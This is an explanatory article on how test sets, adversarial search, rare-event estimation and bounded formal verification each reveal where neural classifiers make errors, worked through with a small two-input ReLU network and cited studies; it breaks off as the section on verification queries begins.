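# Finding where neural classifiers err: what test sets and bounded formal verification each show

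## What it means for a classifier to err

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or a digit from 0 to 9 for a scan of handwriting. A neural classifier computes the label with a neural network, whose numerical parameters are fitted to a large collection of labelled examples during training. Because nobody writes down the rule that separates cats from trucks, engineers can't find its mistakes by reading it. Instead, they can run the network on a test set, a finite collection of inputs with known labels, and count the wrong answers. They can also use formal verification to try to prove that the network's outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a bounded region. Both methods provide evidence about errors, but in ordinary use neither describes the set of inputs that the network gets wrong. How much the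 evidence shows also depends on what counts as an error, which is less settled for neural classifiers than it may seem.

### From numbers to a label

A network takes in a vector, a list of numbers. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so it is a vector of 784 brightness values. The network passes the vector through a series of layers. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes each layer as working in two steps. First, every unit in the layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, sums the products and adds a constant. Then the layer applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier returns the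 label with the highest score.

Without the nonlinear step, all the layers would reduce to a single linear map, and the border between two labels could only be straight. Each ReLU unit allows the border to bend, and a bend in the wrong place causes the classifier to mislabel some inputs.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are pairs (x1, x2) with both numbers between 0 and 1, so they fill the unit square. The hidden units compute h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 - 0.9). The score for "positive" is h1 - 6\*h2 - 1, the score for "negative" is always 0, and a tie counts as positive. Since x1 + x2 never drops below zero on the square, the first ReLU has no effect, and the network answers "positive" exactly when

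g = x1 + x2 - 1 - 6\*ReLU(x1 - 0.9)

is at least 0. For the input (0.5, 0.7) the ReLU term vanishes, g is 0.2, and the label is positive. For (0.95, 0.2) the term contributes -6 × 0.05 = -0.3, g comes to -0.15, and the label is negative.

### The error set

To decide whether "negative" is a mistake for (0.95, 0.2), we need a reference label from outside the network. This is the label the input should get, and it can come from a rule, a measurement or human judgement. Suppose the rule is that an input is positive when x1 + x2 is at least 1. Then (0.95, 0.2) should be positive, and the network is wrong. The error set contains every input in the stated domain (here the unit square) on which the classifier's label differs from the reference label.

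Two cases give the error set of this network. Where x1 is at most 0.9, the ReLU term is zero and g = x1 + x2 - 1, so the network applies the reference rule exactly and makes no errors. Where x1 exceeds 0.9,

g = x1 + x2 - 1 - 6(x1 - 0.9) = x2 - 5\*x1 + 4.4,

and the network answers "positive" only if x2 is at least 5\*x1 - 4.4. The rule requires only that x2 be at least 1 - x1. The two border lines meet at (0.9, 0.1). From there the line of the rule falls to (1, 0), while the line of the network climbs steeply to (1, 0.6). The inputs between them are positive under the rule and negative under the network:

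E = { (x1, x2) : 0.9 < x1 ≤ 1 and 1 - x1 ≤ x2 < 5\*x1 - 4.4 }.

This is a triangle with corners (0.9, 0.1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.6). Its vertical side is 0.6 long and its width is 0.1, so its area is ½ × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03. The network's only errors are positives that it labels negative.

We can see the whole error set here only because the reference label is a formula and there are just two inputs. Practical classifiers usually lack both advantages. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, modelled the reference label for images as a function f that stands for human perception, and the network as an approximation to f built from finitely many examples. Nobody can write f down. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, say that people use neural networks exactly when a logical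 specification of correctness is unavailable. Engineers who had a formula for "cat" would use it instead of a network. The reference label is therefore available only for inputs that somebody has examined or measured, and even then it can be wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes an actual failure from the verdict of the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether a failure occurred, and lists noisy human labels as a weakness of the oracles for classifiers.

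### Inputs without a reference label

Many input vectors have no correct label. A 784-pixel image with 256 brightness levels per pixel can take about 10^1888 forms, and a digit classifier returns a digit for all of them, though nearly all look like static. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) contrast this with conventional software, where a square-root function can raise an exception when given a negative number. A network trained to classify animals returns an animal for a picture of a car. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid when a human can confidently give it a label from the task's own list, and valid images make up a tiny part of the possible pixel combinations.

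The boundary of that valid part is unclear, as their experiment shows. They ran five programs that generate test images by altering an image with a known label until the network's answer changes, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same. Two crowd workers, from a total of 220, then judged each result. For photographs of house numbers, the two workers agreed on whether the picture showed a digit at all in only 68 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the program. Among the pictures that both accepted as digits, on average only 38 percent still showed the original digit. One picture generated from a 5 looked like a 1 to the assessors. A network that answers "1" for that picture is right, but the generator records a misclassification. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) accordingly sorts generated images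 into those that are valid and keep their label, those that are valid but have a different label, and those that are invalid.

An image that blends two categories falls between their labels. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) overlaid pairs of small photographs in known proportions, told 81 people which two categories each blend contained, and asked them to estimate the proportion and their confidence in the estimate. Average confidence was 0.79 for 10/90 blends and 0.63 for 50/50 blends. The typical estimate for an even blend was close to even, but estimates for individual images could be far off. Participants judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99 percent bird. They estimated proportions rather than choosing single labels, so the result bears only indirectly on reference labels. Still, a classifier has to return one category for an even blend,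 and neither the mixing proportions nor human judgments determine which category would be correct.

The error set is therefore only partly defined. An input with a reference label either belongs to it or doesn't, but membership is undefined for static or an even blend unless someone adds a convention, such as an extra label "none of these".

Other inputs have a right label that nobody has recorded. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, faced this problem in their own example, a unit square divided into 250 × 250 cells. They gave each cell that contained data the label of that data. For each empty cell, they sampled random points and took a majority vote among the classifier's own predictions, assuming that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. The two-input network above violates that assumption.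 In an empty cell wholly inside the error triangle, it would predict "negative" at every sampled point, so the method would assign "negative" as the true label and find no errors there.

It is also a mistake to treat a change of label as an error. When an input x is altered slightly to give x', the new prediction can be compared with the old prediction, the true label of x, or the true label of x'. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found all three comparisons in the literature. Only a mismatch with the true label of x' guarantees that x' lies in the error set. The three comparisons agree if the network was right about x and the alteration doesn't change the true label, but they can differ otherwise. For example, the small network's prediction changes from negative to positive between (0.5, 0.49) and (0.5, 0.51), though it is correct at both points.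 It is wrong at both (0.97, 0.2) and (0.98, 0.2), even though its prediction stays the same. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme case of a useless classifier that labels every input "dogs", so no perturbation can change its prediction.

### From the error set to the error rate

The error set records where a classifier is wrong and carries no information about how often anyone will meet those inputs. For that one needs the operational distribution, the probabilities with which inputs occur where the classifier is in use. The error rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution lies in the error set. With density p(x) over the domain X, it is

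error rate = ∫ over X of 1[x ∈ E] p(x) dx,

where the bracket is 1 for inputs in the error set E and 0 for all others. Zhao and colleagues use this integral under the name "probability of misclassification per input".

The error rate depends on the density of the inputs as well as on the error set. Suppose three people use the small network, so the error set is the same for all of them. The first has inputs spread evenly over the square, and her error rate equals the area of the triangle, 3 percent. The second has only inputs with x1 below 0.9 and never sees an error. The third has inputs spread evenly over the strip where x1 is at least 0.9. The strip has area 0.1 and contains the whole triangle, which has area 0.03, so his error rate is 30 percent.

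Software engineers knew well before neural networks that the number of distinct faults in a system is a poor guide to its reliability. Zhao recalls a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. The size of a classifier's error set, taken alone, is a poor guide to reliability for the same reason.

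### How much, whether any, and which

People who ask about a classifier's errors may want to know how much of the operational distribution it fails on, whether it fails on any input in a given region, or which inputs it fails on. Huang and colleagues distinguished the first two questions early on. The traditional measure, risk, is the probability of misclassification weighted by the distribution of inputs. Their safety property, by contrast, applies to a single point and a region around it. The network is safe there if it assigns every point in the region the same class, regardless of how likely those points are.

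A high average score leaves the regional question open, and their two-input demonstration is a good illustration. They trained a network on 5,000 points to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve, and its accuracy exceeded 99 percent. In the square that extends one unit either way from the point (3.59, 1.11), its label nevertheless changed. A check of the centre and eight surrounding points missed the change, and a finer search found it. (It counts as an error on their assumption that all points in such a region share one true class.)

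In high dimensions, a classifier can make no errors on a very large random test set and still have errors close to randomly drawn points. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a 500-dimensional task in which a classifier must tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, so a formula gives the correct label. A trained ReLU network made no errors on 20 million random points. The researchers then started from random points and moved each along its own sphere in the direction that made the network's answer worse. On the inner sphere, this search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors, though the researchers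 note that this does not prove none exist.

A second network of theirs shows how little an error rate reveals about which inputs fail. Its border is the ellipsoid α1\*z1² + ... + α500\*z500² = 1, where z is a rotated version of the input. The network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. If one coefficient exceeds 1, the point where that axis meets the inner sphere falls outside the ellipsoid and gets the wrong label. After training on a million examples, 325 of the 500 coefficients were out of range, but the estimated error rate was about 10^-20. A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too large and too small average out. The network fails only on points that have much of their length along a few axes with out-of-range coefficients, and random sampling almost never produces such points.

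The small network shows the same thing in two dimensions. Swapping the roles of x1 and x2 changes the penalty to 6\*ReLU(x2 - 0.9) and moves the error triangle to the opposite corner of the square. Under the uniform distribution, the original and swapped networks both have an error rate of exactly 3 percent, but they share no errors.

A "yes" to the regional question also doesn't show how much of the region fails. If the 6 in the small network is replaced by a smaller positive number a, the area of the triangle becomes 0.005\*a. The area is 0.03 at a = 6 and 0.00003 at a = 0.006, and the square contains an error in both cases. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) works through a case near the other end of the scale, a small ReLU network on the unit square whose output must never be negative. The input (1, 0) gives -5, so a verifier that only has to answer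 yes or no can stop there. On a grid with spacing 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 points (87.7 percent) violate the requirement, compared with 330 points for the network with the error triangle. Such a count gives every grid point equal weight, so it matches an operational error rate only for a user whose inputs are uniform.

In some settings, the questions do constrain one another. For the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, a theorem of Gilmer and colleagues implies that if a classifier has a 1 percent error rate, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.1, however the errors are arranged. Diochnos and colleagues proved a similar result for strings of bits drawn uniformly at random. With 10,000 bits and a 1 percent error rate, at least half of all strings are within roughly 117 bit flips of an error. Both results depend on the geometry of those particular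 distributions, and Diochnos and colleagues say that theirs does not cover images or voices. No similar result holds in the unit square, where an input on the left edge is at least 0.9 away from the nearest error.

A complete answer to "which inputs fail?" would also settle the other two questions. Given the inequalities for E, anyone can check whether a region overlaps the triangle, and anyone who also has the operational distribution can compute the error rate. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) treats a question of this type as the formal problem of listing every region of the input domain on which a stated property holds. Stanford AI Lab, writing about systems that act in an environment, distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.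 The first two tasks each produce a single counterexample, which falls well short of listing every region.

Partial answers can still be useful. A failing subset is a part of the input space where errors are certain or much more frequent than overall, with a description that can be checked on new inputs. The triangle is one example, and the strip where x1 is greater than 0.9 is a cruder one. The strip contains every error of the small network, along with many inputs that the network labels correctly. Under the uniform distribution, the error rate in the strip is 30 percent, ten times the overall rate, and a user can tell whether an input falls there by checking x1 alone.

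## What tests on finitely many inputs establish

A tester who has no formula for the error set can still estimate how much of the operational distribution falls inside it. She draws n inputs at random from that distribution, obtains a reference label for each, runs the classifier, and counts the k inputs on which the classifier's label differs from the reference label. She estimates the error rate as k/n. The accuracy of this estimate depends on n, and very small error rates soon require more inputs than she could collect.

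### From a count of errors to a bound

If the draws are independent and the true error rate is p, the number of errors follows the binomial distribution:

P(k errors) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 - p)^(n - k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n. The small network from the first section has p = 0.03 when inputs are spread evenly over the unit square. A hundred tests then produce three errors on average, but exactly three in only about 23 percent of test sets. With probability 0.97^100, about 4.8 percent, they produce none, and the tester sees a perfect score from a network that mislabels a whole triangle.

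The Clopper-Pearson interval turns an observed count of k errors in n tests into a range of plausible error rates. At 95 percent confidence, its lower end is the error rate at which the probability of k or more errors is 2.5 percent, and its upper end is the error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is 2.5 percent. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives both ends as quantiles of the beta distribution, Beta⁻¹(0.025; k, n - k + 1) and Beta⁻¹(0.975; k + 1, n - k), which standard statistics packages can compute. Three errors in 100 tests give an interval from 0.6 to 8.5 percent, and 300 errors in 10,000 tests give one from 2.7 to 3.4 percent.

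The interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, though it is often wider than necessary, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out. The central limit theorem (the CLT in that title) justifies the simpler textbook formula k/n ± 1.96 × √(k/n × (1 - k/n) / n). When k = 0, this formula gives an interval of zero width, so a perfect score on ten inputs would wrongly imply that the classifier never errs.

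For the case of no errors there is a shortcut. A classifier with error rate p passes n tests with probability (1 - p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 - 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n tests without an error, we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommended the rule, which the statistician Hanley had published in 1983, to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single major vascular injury. The series were so short that they were compatible with injury rates from 4 in 1,000 up to 12 in 100. (The two-sided interval above reserves only 2.5 percent for each end, so its upper limit after n clean tests is nearer 3.7/n.)

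The 95 percent confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a true statement. After 100 error-free tests, the exact bound is 2.95 percent. This bound is false for the small network, which has an error rate of 3 percent. A tester would report it whenever all 100 inputs miss the triangle, which happens 4.8 percent of the time. Choosing a network by its test score makes false bounds common. Suppose an engineer trains twenty networks with an error rate of 3 percent each, tests every one on its own 100 inputs, and keeps the best. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score, and therefore a false bound, is about 62 percent. The 95 percent confidence level applies to a classifier chosen before the test inputs are drawn.

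### The cost of very small error rates

By the rule of three, an error-rate bound of one in a thousand takes 3,000 error-free tests, and a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion. Running a network that many times may be feasible, but a person who needs ten seconds to label each image would work for about 950 years without a break.

Requirements of this order are normal in aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is the classic statement of the problem, for a failure probability of 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. It treats software as a deterministic program that receives random inputs, which also describes a classifier receiving inputs from its operational distribution. A program that fails with probability p per input fails at least once in n inputs with probability 1 - (1 - p)^n. At ten inputs per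 second, a ten-hour flight involves 360,000 inputs, so p can be at most 2.78 × 10^-15. A program that just meets the requirement would run for an expected 10^10 hours, or 1,141,550 years, before failing once. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an expected 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts, and neither avoids the long tests. The first is to track a program's failure rate as programmers remove its bugs, then extrapolate the trend. For one experimental program, the rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over the first six bugs, and a fitted line reached the target after the 23rd. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

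The second shortcut is to have several separately written programs vote and to multiply their failure probabilities, which is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence would put joint failures at roughly one in 10^10 hours, but if the real rate were one in 10^7, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures and so would not expose the false assumption. Knight and Leveson had already found evidence against independence in an experiment that ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Coincident errors were far more frequent than independence predicts. Multiplying the error rates of several neural networks requires the same assumption.

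Some slow systems avoid this problem. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same requirement drops to 1.32 years. However, Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. For image classifiers, a human labeller usually has to do the checking. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that one can claim only "relatively modest" reliability with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 contains a similar warning about probabilistic testing.

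### Equal scores, different errors

Two classifiers can have the same error rate without making the same errors, as with the swapped network in the first section. Another classifier for the same task might apply the correct rule with a slightly misplaced threshold, answering "positive" when x1 + x2 is at least 1.0305. Its error set is the thin band between x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 + x2 = 1.0305, which runs from one corner of the square to the opposite one. The area of the band is ½ - ½ × 0.9695², or 0.030, so its error rate is also 3 percent. Like the original network, it errs only by labelling positives as negative. The two would score about the same on a uniform test set of any size.

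They perform very differently once the inputs come from somewhere else:

| Inputs spread evenly over | Original network | Shifted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| the whole square | 3% | 3% |
| the part where x1 is below 0.9 | 0% | 3% |
| the part where x1 is above 0.9 | 30% | 3% |
| the part where x1 + x2 is between 0.95 and 1.05 | 5% | 31% |

The shifted threshold is better for inputs with large x1, and the original network is better for inputs close to the border. The uniform score doesn't help a user with either kind of input choose between them. The individual test errors give a hint, because all of the original network's errors have x1 above 0.9. A later section covers methods for grouping errors this way.

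The error rate on a mixture of these groups is the average of their error rates, weighted by each group's share of the inputs. If half of a new user's inputs come from the right-hand strip and half from the rest of the square, the original network's error rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0% = 15%, even though the network has not changed.

If no input is more than c times as likely in use as it was in testing, the error rate in use is at most c times the error rate in testing. For example, inputs confined to the strip are ten times as dense there as uniform inputs, and the original network's error rate rises tenfold, the most this bound allows. If the distribution in use includes inputs that the test distribution never produced, no such c exists and the tests give no bound on the error rate in use.

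### Wrong labels and new test sets

The binomial interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the test labels are correct, and it applies only to the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn. Researchers have found that both limitations matter for the most widely used image datasets.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten common test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged items whose labels had low probability under a trained model. Crowd workers then reviewed the flagged items and confirmed that about half were mislabeled. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average, and about 6 percent in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Both figures are lower limits because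 nobody checked the unflagged items.

Label errors of that size matter most for good classifiers. In a two-label task, suppose that a classifier errs on 3 percent of inputs and that 3 percent of test labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's errors. The classifier's output then differs from the test label on 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.03, or 5.8 percent, of inputs, so the measured error rate is nearly double the true one. If the classifier has instead learned the labellers' mistakes, the measured rate can be too low.

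*When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine et al., 2022) reviewed by hand every remaining mistake made by some of the strongest ImageNet models of the day, and judged that nearly half were not mistakes. Counting disagreements with the labels had therefore become a poor way to estimate these models' error rate, however narrow the confidence interval.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the other assumption in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Existing models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point, so chance can't explain the ImageNet drop. The models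 kept nearly the same ranking, which counts against the suspicion that their good scores came from years of tuning to the old test sets.

Part of the drop came from how the researchers matched the new images to the old. They measured how easy an image was by the share of annotators who accepted a given label for it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that this share is noisy when it is based on few annotators, so selecting images by it lets in some that are harder than they appear. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. On their account, most of the drop reflects a difference between the new and original distributions that the researchers had tried to prevent.

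### Searching for errors

Testers can search for errors instead of waiting for them to turn up at random. Pei, Wang and colleagues argue in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that accuracy on a random test set was never designed to expose rare failures, and that blindly gathering more data wastes effort and still misses many of them.

The best-known search is projected gradient descent, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues made a standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attacker starts with an input whose reference label is known and looks for an error inside its epsilon-ball, the set of inputs within distance epsilon. She needs a loss, a number that grows as the score of the correct label falls behind the others. The attack then runs as follows:

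1. Pick a starting point in the ball, usually at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each input value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If the point has left the ball, project it back by resetting each value to the nearest permitted one.
5. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise return to step 2, up to a set number of rounds.

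For the small network, take the input (0.88, 0.30) and epsilon = 0.08. Every point in the ball has x1 + x2 of at least 1.02, so every reference label is positive and any change of label is an error. The attacker tries to push g, the network's score difference, below zero. Starting from the centre, where g is 0.18, steps of 0.04 lower both inputs, first to (0.84, 0.26) and then to (0.80, 0.22), the corner of the ball. The attack fails there because g is 0.02, so the network still outputs a positive label, and each further step leaves the ball and is projected back to the same corner. An attack that starts at (0.92, 0.30) succeeds, because the second hidden unit is active there and g falls as x1 rises. One step leads to (0.96, 0.26), where g is -0.14 and the network is wrong.

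The search leads to an error from about 37.5 percent of random starting points in this ball, those to the right of x1 = 0.9. Errors make up only 12.5 percent of the ball, so the search succeeds three times as often as random sampling. The gain can be far greater in high dimensions. On the 500-dimensional spheres described in the first section, such a search found errors close to random points after 20 million random tests had found none.

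Fuzzing searches for failures without using gradients. A fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, picks one, changes it at random, and runs the program on the result. It reports the changed input if it fails a check, and adds it to the pool if it makes the program behave in a new way. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) adapted this method to neural networks in *TensorFuzz*, which counts an input as new when the network's internal activations are far from all those recorded so far. They used it to look for failures that can be detected without a reference label, including numerical failures, such as outputs that aren't numbers, and disagreements between a network and a lower-precision copy of it.

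Engineers often measure how thoroughly ordinary software has been tested by the share of program statements that the tests execute. This measure is useless for a neural network, because a single input executes every statement. Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of units that at least one test input activates. Their tool, DeepXplore, computes a change to an image that would activate an inactive unit, then adjusts the change to make it realistic, such as a uniform brightening. A second tool, DeepTest, adds fog or rain to road scenes and reports an error when the network's steering angle differs from the human label by more than a tolerance. The tolerance depends on how accurately the network steers on the original images. The developers report that their tools found thousands of errors in programs including image classifiers, malware detectors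 and driving systems.

Coverage-guided searches find errors, but this doesn't show that coverage measures how thorough the testing was. In the small network, the second hidden unit is active only when x1 exceeds 0.9, so a tester trying to raise coverage from 50 to 100 percent would look in the strip that contains every error. But the single input (0.95, 0.9) activates both units, and the network labels it correctly, so the tester could reach full coverage without finding an error. For the shifted threshold, which needs only one hidden unit, almost any input gives full coverage.

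Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested neuron coverage experimentally in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term to existing attacks that rewarded activating more units, and compared the resulting test sets. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected defects, less natural-looking inputs, and errors concentrated on fewer labels. Because the test sets came from attacks, the result might not apply to collections of ordinary photographs, but it is a strong reason not to accept a coverage figure as evidence of a low error rate.

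A random test set gives an estimate of the error rate because the tester knows how likely she was to draw each input. Searching for errors doesn't give such an estimate, because an attacker deliberately picks inputs the classifier gets wrong, and the number she finds depends on her skill and patience. One counterexample can't refute the claim that errors in a region are rarer than one in a million, a point Mangal and colleagues make about probabilistic properties in general.

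### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some methods fall between sampling and search, looking for failures while keeping track of the probabilities. The simplest is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution concentrated on likely failures, then weights each input by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. For the small network, she could draw only from the strip where x1 exceeds 0.9. Inputs there are ten times as dense as under the uniform distribution, so each gets a weight of 0.1. Errors make up 30 percent of the draws, so the estimated error rate for the whole square is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3 percent. A hundred draws from the strip give as precise an estimate as almost 1,400 from the square.

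The gain depends on guessing correctly where the errors are. For the classifier with the shifted threshold, the same procedure gives an error rate of 0.1 × 3 percent, or 0.3 percent. This is a tenth of the true rate, because nine tenths of that classifier's errors lie outside the strip. To avoid this, the sampling distribution must give some probability to every input that the classifier might get wrong.

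*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multilevel splitting to estimate the probability that a random input violates a property. The method needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input comes to violating the property, with s(x) ≥ 0 for a violation. The tester draws, say, 10,000 inputs from the input distribution and sets a first level at the score that the top tenth reach. She replaces the rest with copies of that top tenth. She then makes a long series of small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that would take its score below the level. This spreads the copies over the whole set of inputs above the level, and she sets a second level at the score that the top tenth of them reach. She repeats these steps until the level reaches zero, then multiplies the fractions from all the stages. Six stages with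 a fraction of one tenth each give an estimate of 10^-6, though no stage involves an event rarer than one in ten.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a network that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. The network was small enough that formal verification had already settled all 500 of its stated properties, showing that 172 could be violated and 328 couldn't. With splitting, they found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per run, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Plain sampling missed the eight properties with the rarest violations, even with 10^10 inputs per property. For the more common violations, the two methods gave matching estimates. They also ran splitting on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where an estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

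These figures are probabilities under a distribution that the tester chose, typically uniform over a small ball around one image, and not operational error rates. The estimates are exactly unbiased only if the random moves spread the copies perfectly at each level. In the experiments, more moves helped, and keeping too large a fraction of the copies at each level introduced bias.

Splitting and importance sampling both have to find actual failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether one can estimate the probability of a failure without finding any. They worked with small language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and so act as classifiers with 48,262 labels. The task was to estimate how often a given token is the model's top prediction when the input tokens are drawn at random from a specified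 distribution. This event stands in for an output that a developer would never want to see, though it isn't itself an error. Using about four billion random inputs per model and distribution, they established the true probabilities for 256 tokens in the range from 10^-9 to 10^-5. Each method was then limited to 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to produce such an event more than occasionally.

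The extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, starts from the model's last-layer activations on n random inputs. It splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token, so none of the sampled inputs has to produce it.

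Both versions of importance sampling that Wu and Hilton tried, which used gradients to find promising tokens, had lower average loss than the extrapolation method. Extrapolation in turn beat a baseline that fits a bell curve to score differences, but that baseline was barely better than guessing the best constant. Still, any search for an input that produces a particular output must fail in some cases. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find such an input, but the output's probability can still be estimated by treating the hash as random. The experiments covered only single-token outputs and inputs with independent tokens, so they are far from the long outputs that worry developers most.

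Later work has made the ranking less clear. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that uncorrelated parts needn't be independent, so the extrapolation method tends to overestimate rare events. They applied multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the inputs, which avoids searching through discrete text but relies on a fitted distribution of activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the older extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The choice of estimator may therefore depend on whether a missed catastrophe or a false alarm is worse.

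Even good extrapolation stops being informative when events are rare enough. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) compares methods for estimating the probability of rare events in plain layered networks with random weights. One method, cumulant propagation, uses the network's weights to compute the mean, spread and skew of its values, layer by layer. When an event's probability was below one divided by the number of samples, cumulant propagation gave better estimates than any of the sampling methods. At sufficiently small probabilities, however, no method did significantly better than an estimate of zero.

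### What a failed search proves

A failed attack supports a much weaker conclusion than the 3/n bound from a random test set without errors. Suppose an attack on the ball around (0.88, 0.30) finds no errors from ten random starting points. The rule behind the 3/n bound then gives 95 percent confidence that this attack would succeed from at most about 26 percent of all possible starting points. This limits only the attack's success rate, and errors may still occupy any part of the ball that the attack doesn't reach, as when the run from the centre ended in the wrong corner.

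An attack can fail to find errors that a classifier still makes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine proposed defences against attacks, all accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked at least partly by making gradients useless to the attacker, for example by adding steps that have no gradient or by randomising the input. The errors remained, and attacks adapted to each defence overcame six of the seven completely and one partially.

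A splitting run that finds no violation stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a threshold the tester set in advance. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set the threshold to e^-250, about 10^-109. This result was correct for all 328 properties of the collision network that couldn't be violated, but they knew this only because formal verification had already shown that those properties held. They note that counterexamples can have a total probability below the threshold, or even exactly zero, as a single point does under a continuous distribution. Such counterexamples matter mainly when an adversary chooses the inputs, because inputs that arrive by chance are very unlikely to include them.

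Finite testing proves that a classifier has a property only when the tests cover every input in question. VeriVis, a tool described by Pei and colleagues, does this when it checks whether a classifier keeps its label under every rotation of an image by up to five degrees. There are infinitely many angles, but pixels take whole-number values at whole-number positions, so the rotations produce only finitely many different images, and the tool tests them all. Small changes to individual pixels produce too many images to test. If each of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit may rise or fall by one brightness level or stay the same, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374.

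## How verification proves a property of a bounded region

A computer can sometimes prove in seconds a fact about a digit classifier's output on 10^374 images, far more than anyone could test individually. The network's weights determine its output for every input, so a program can calculate with a whole region of inputs at once. The proof covers that region and one stated condition on the output.

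### The query and its verdicts

A verification query consists of a network and a specification, which is a pair of conditions. The input condition fixes which inputs to consider, and the output condition fixes what the output must satisfy on all of them. One specification for the two-input network from the first section is:

- input condition: 0.75 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.95 and 0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6
- output condition: g ≥ 0

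Since g ≥ 0 means "positive", the query asks whether the network labels this whole box positive.

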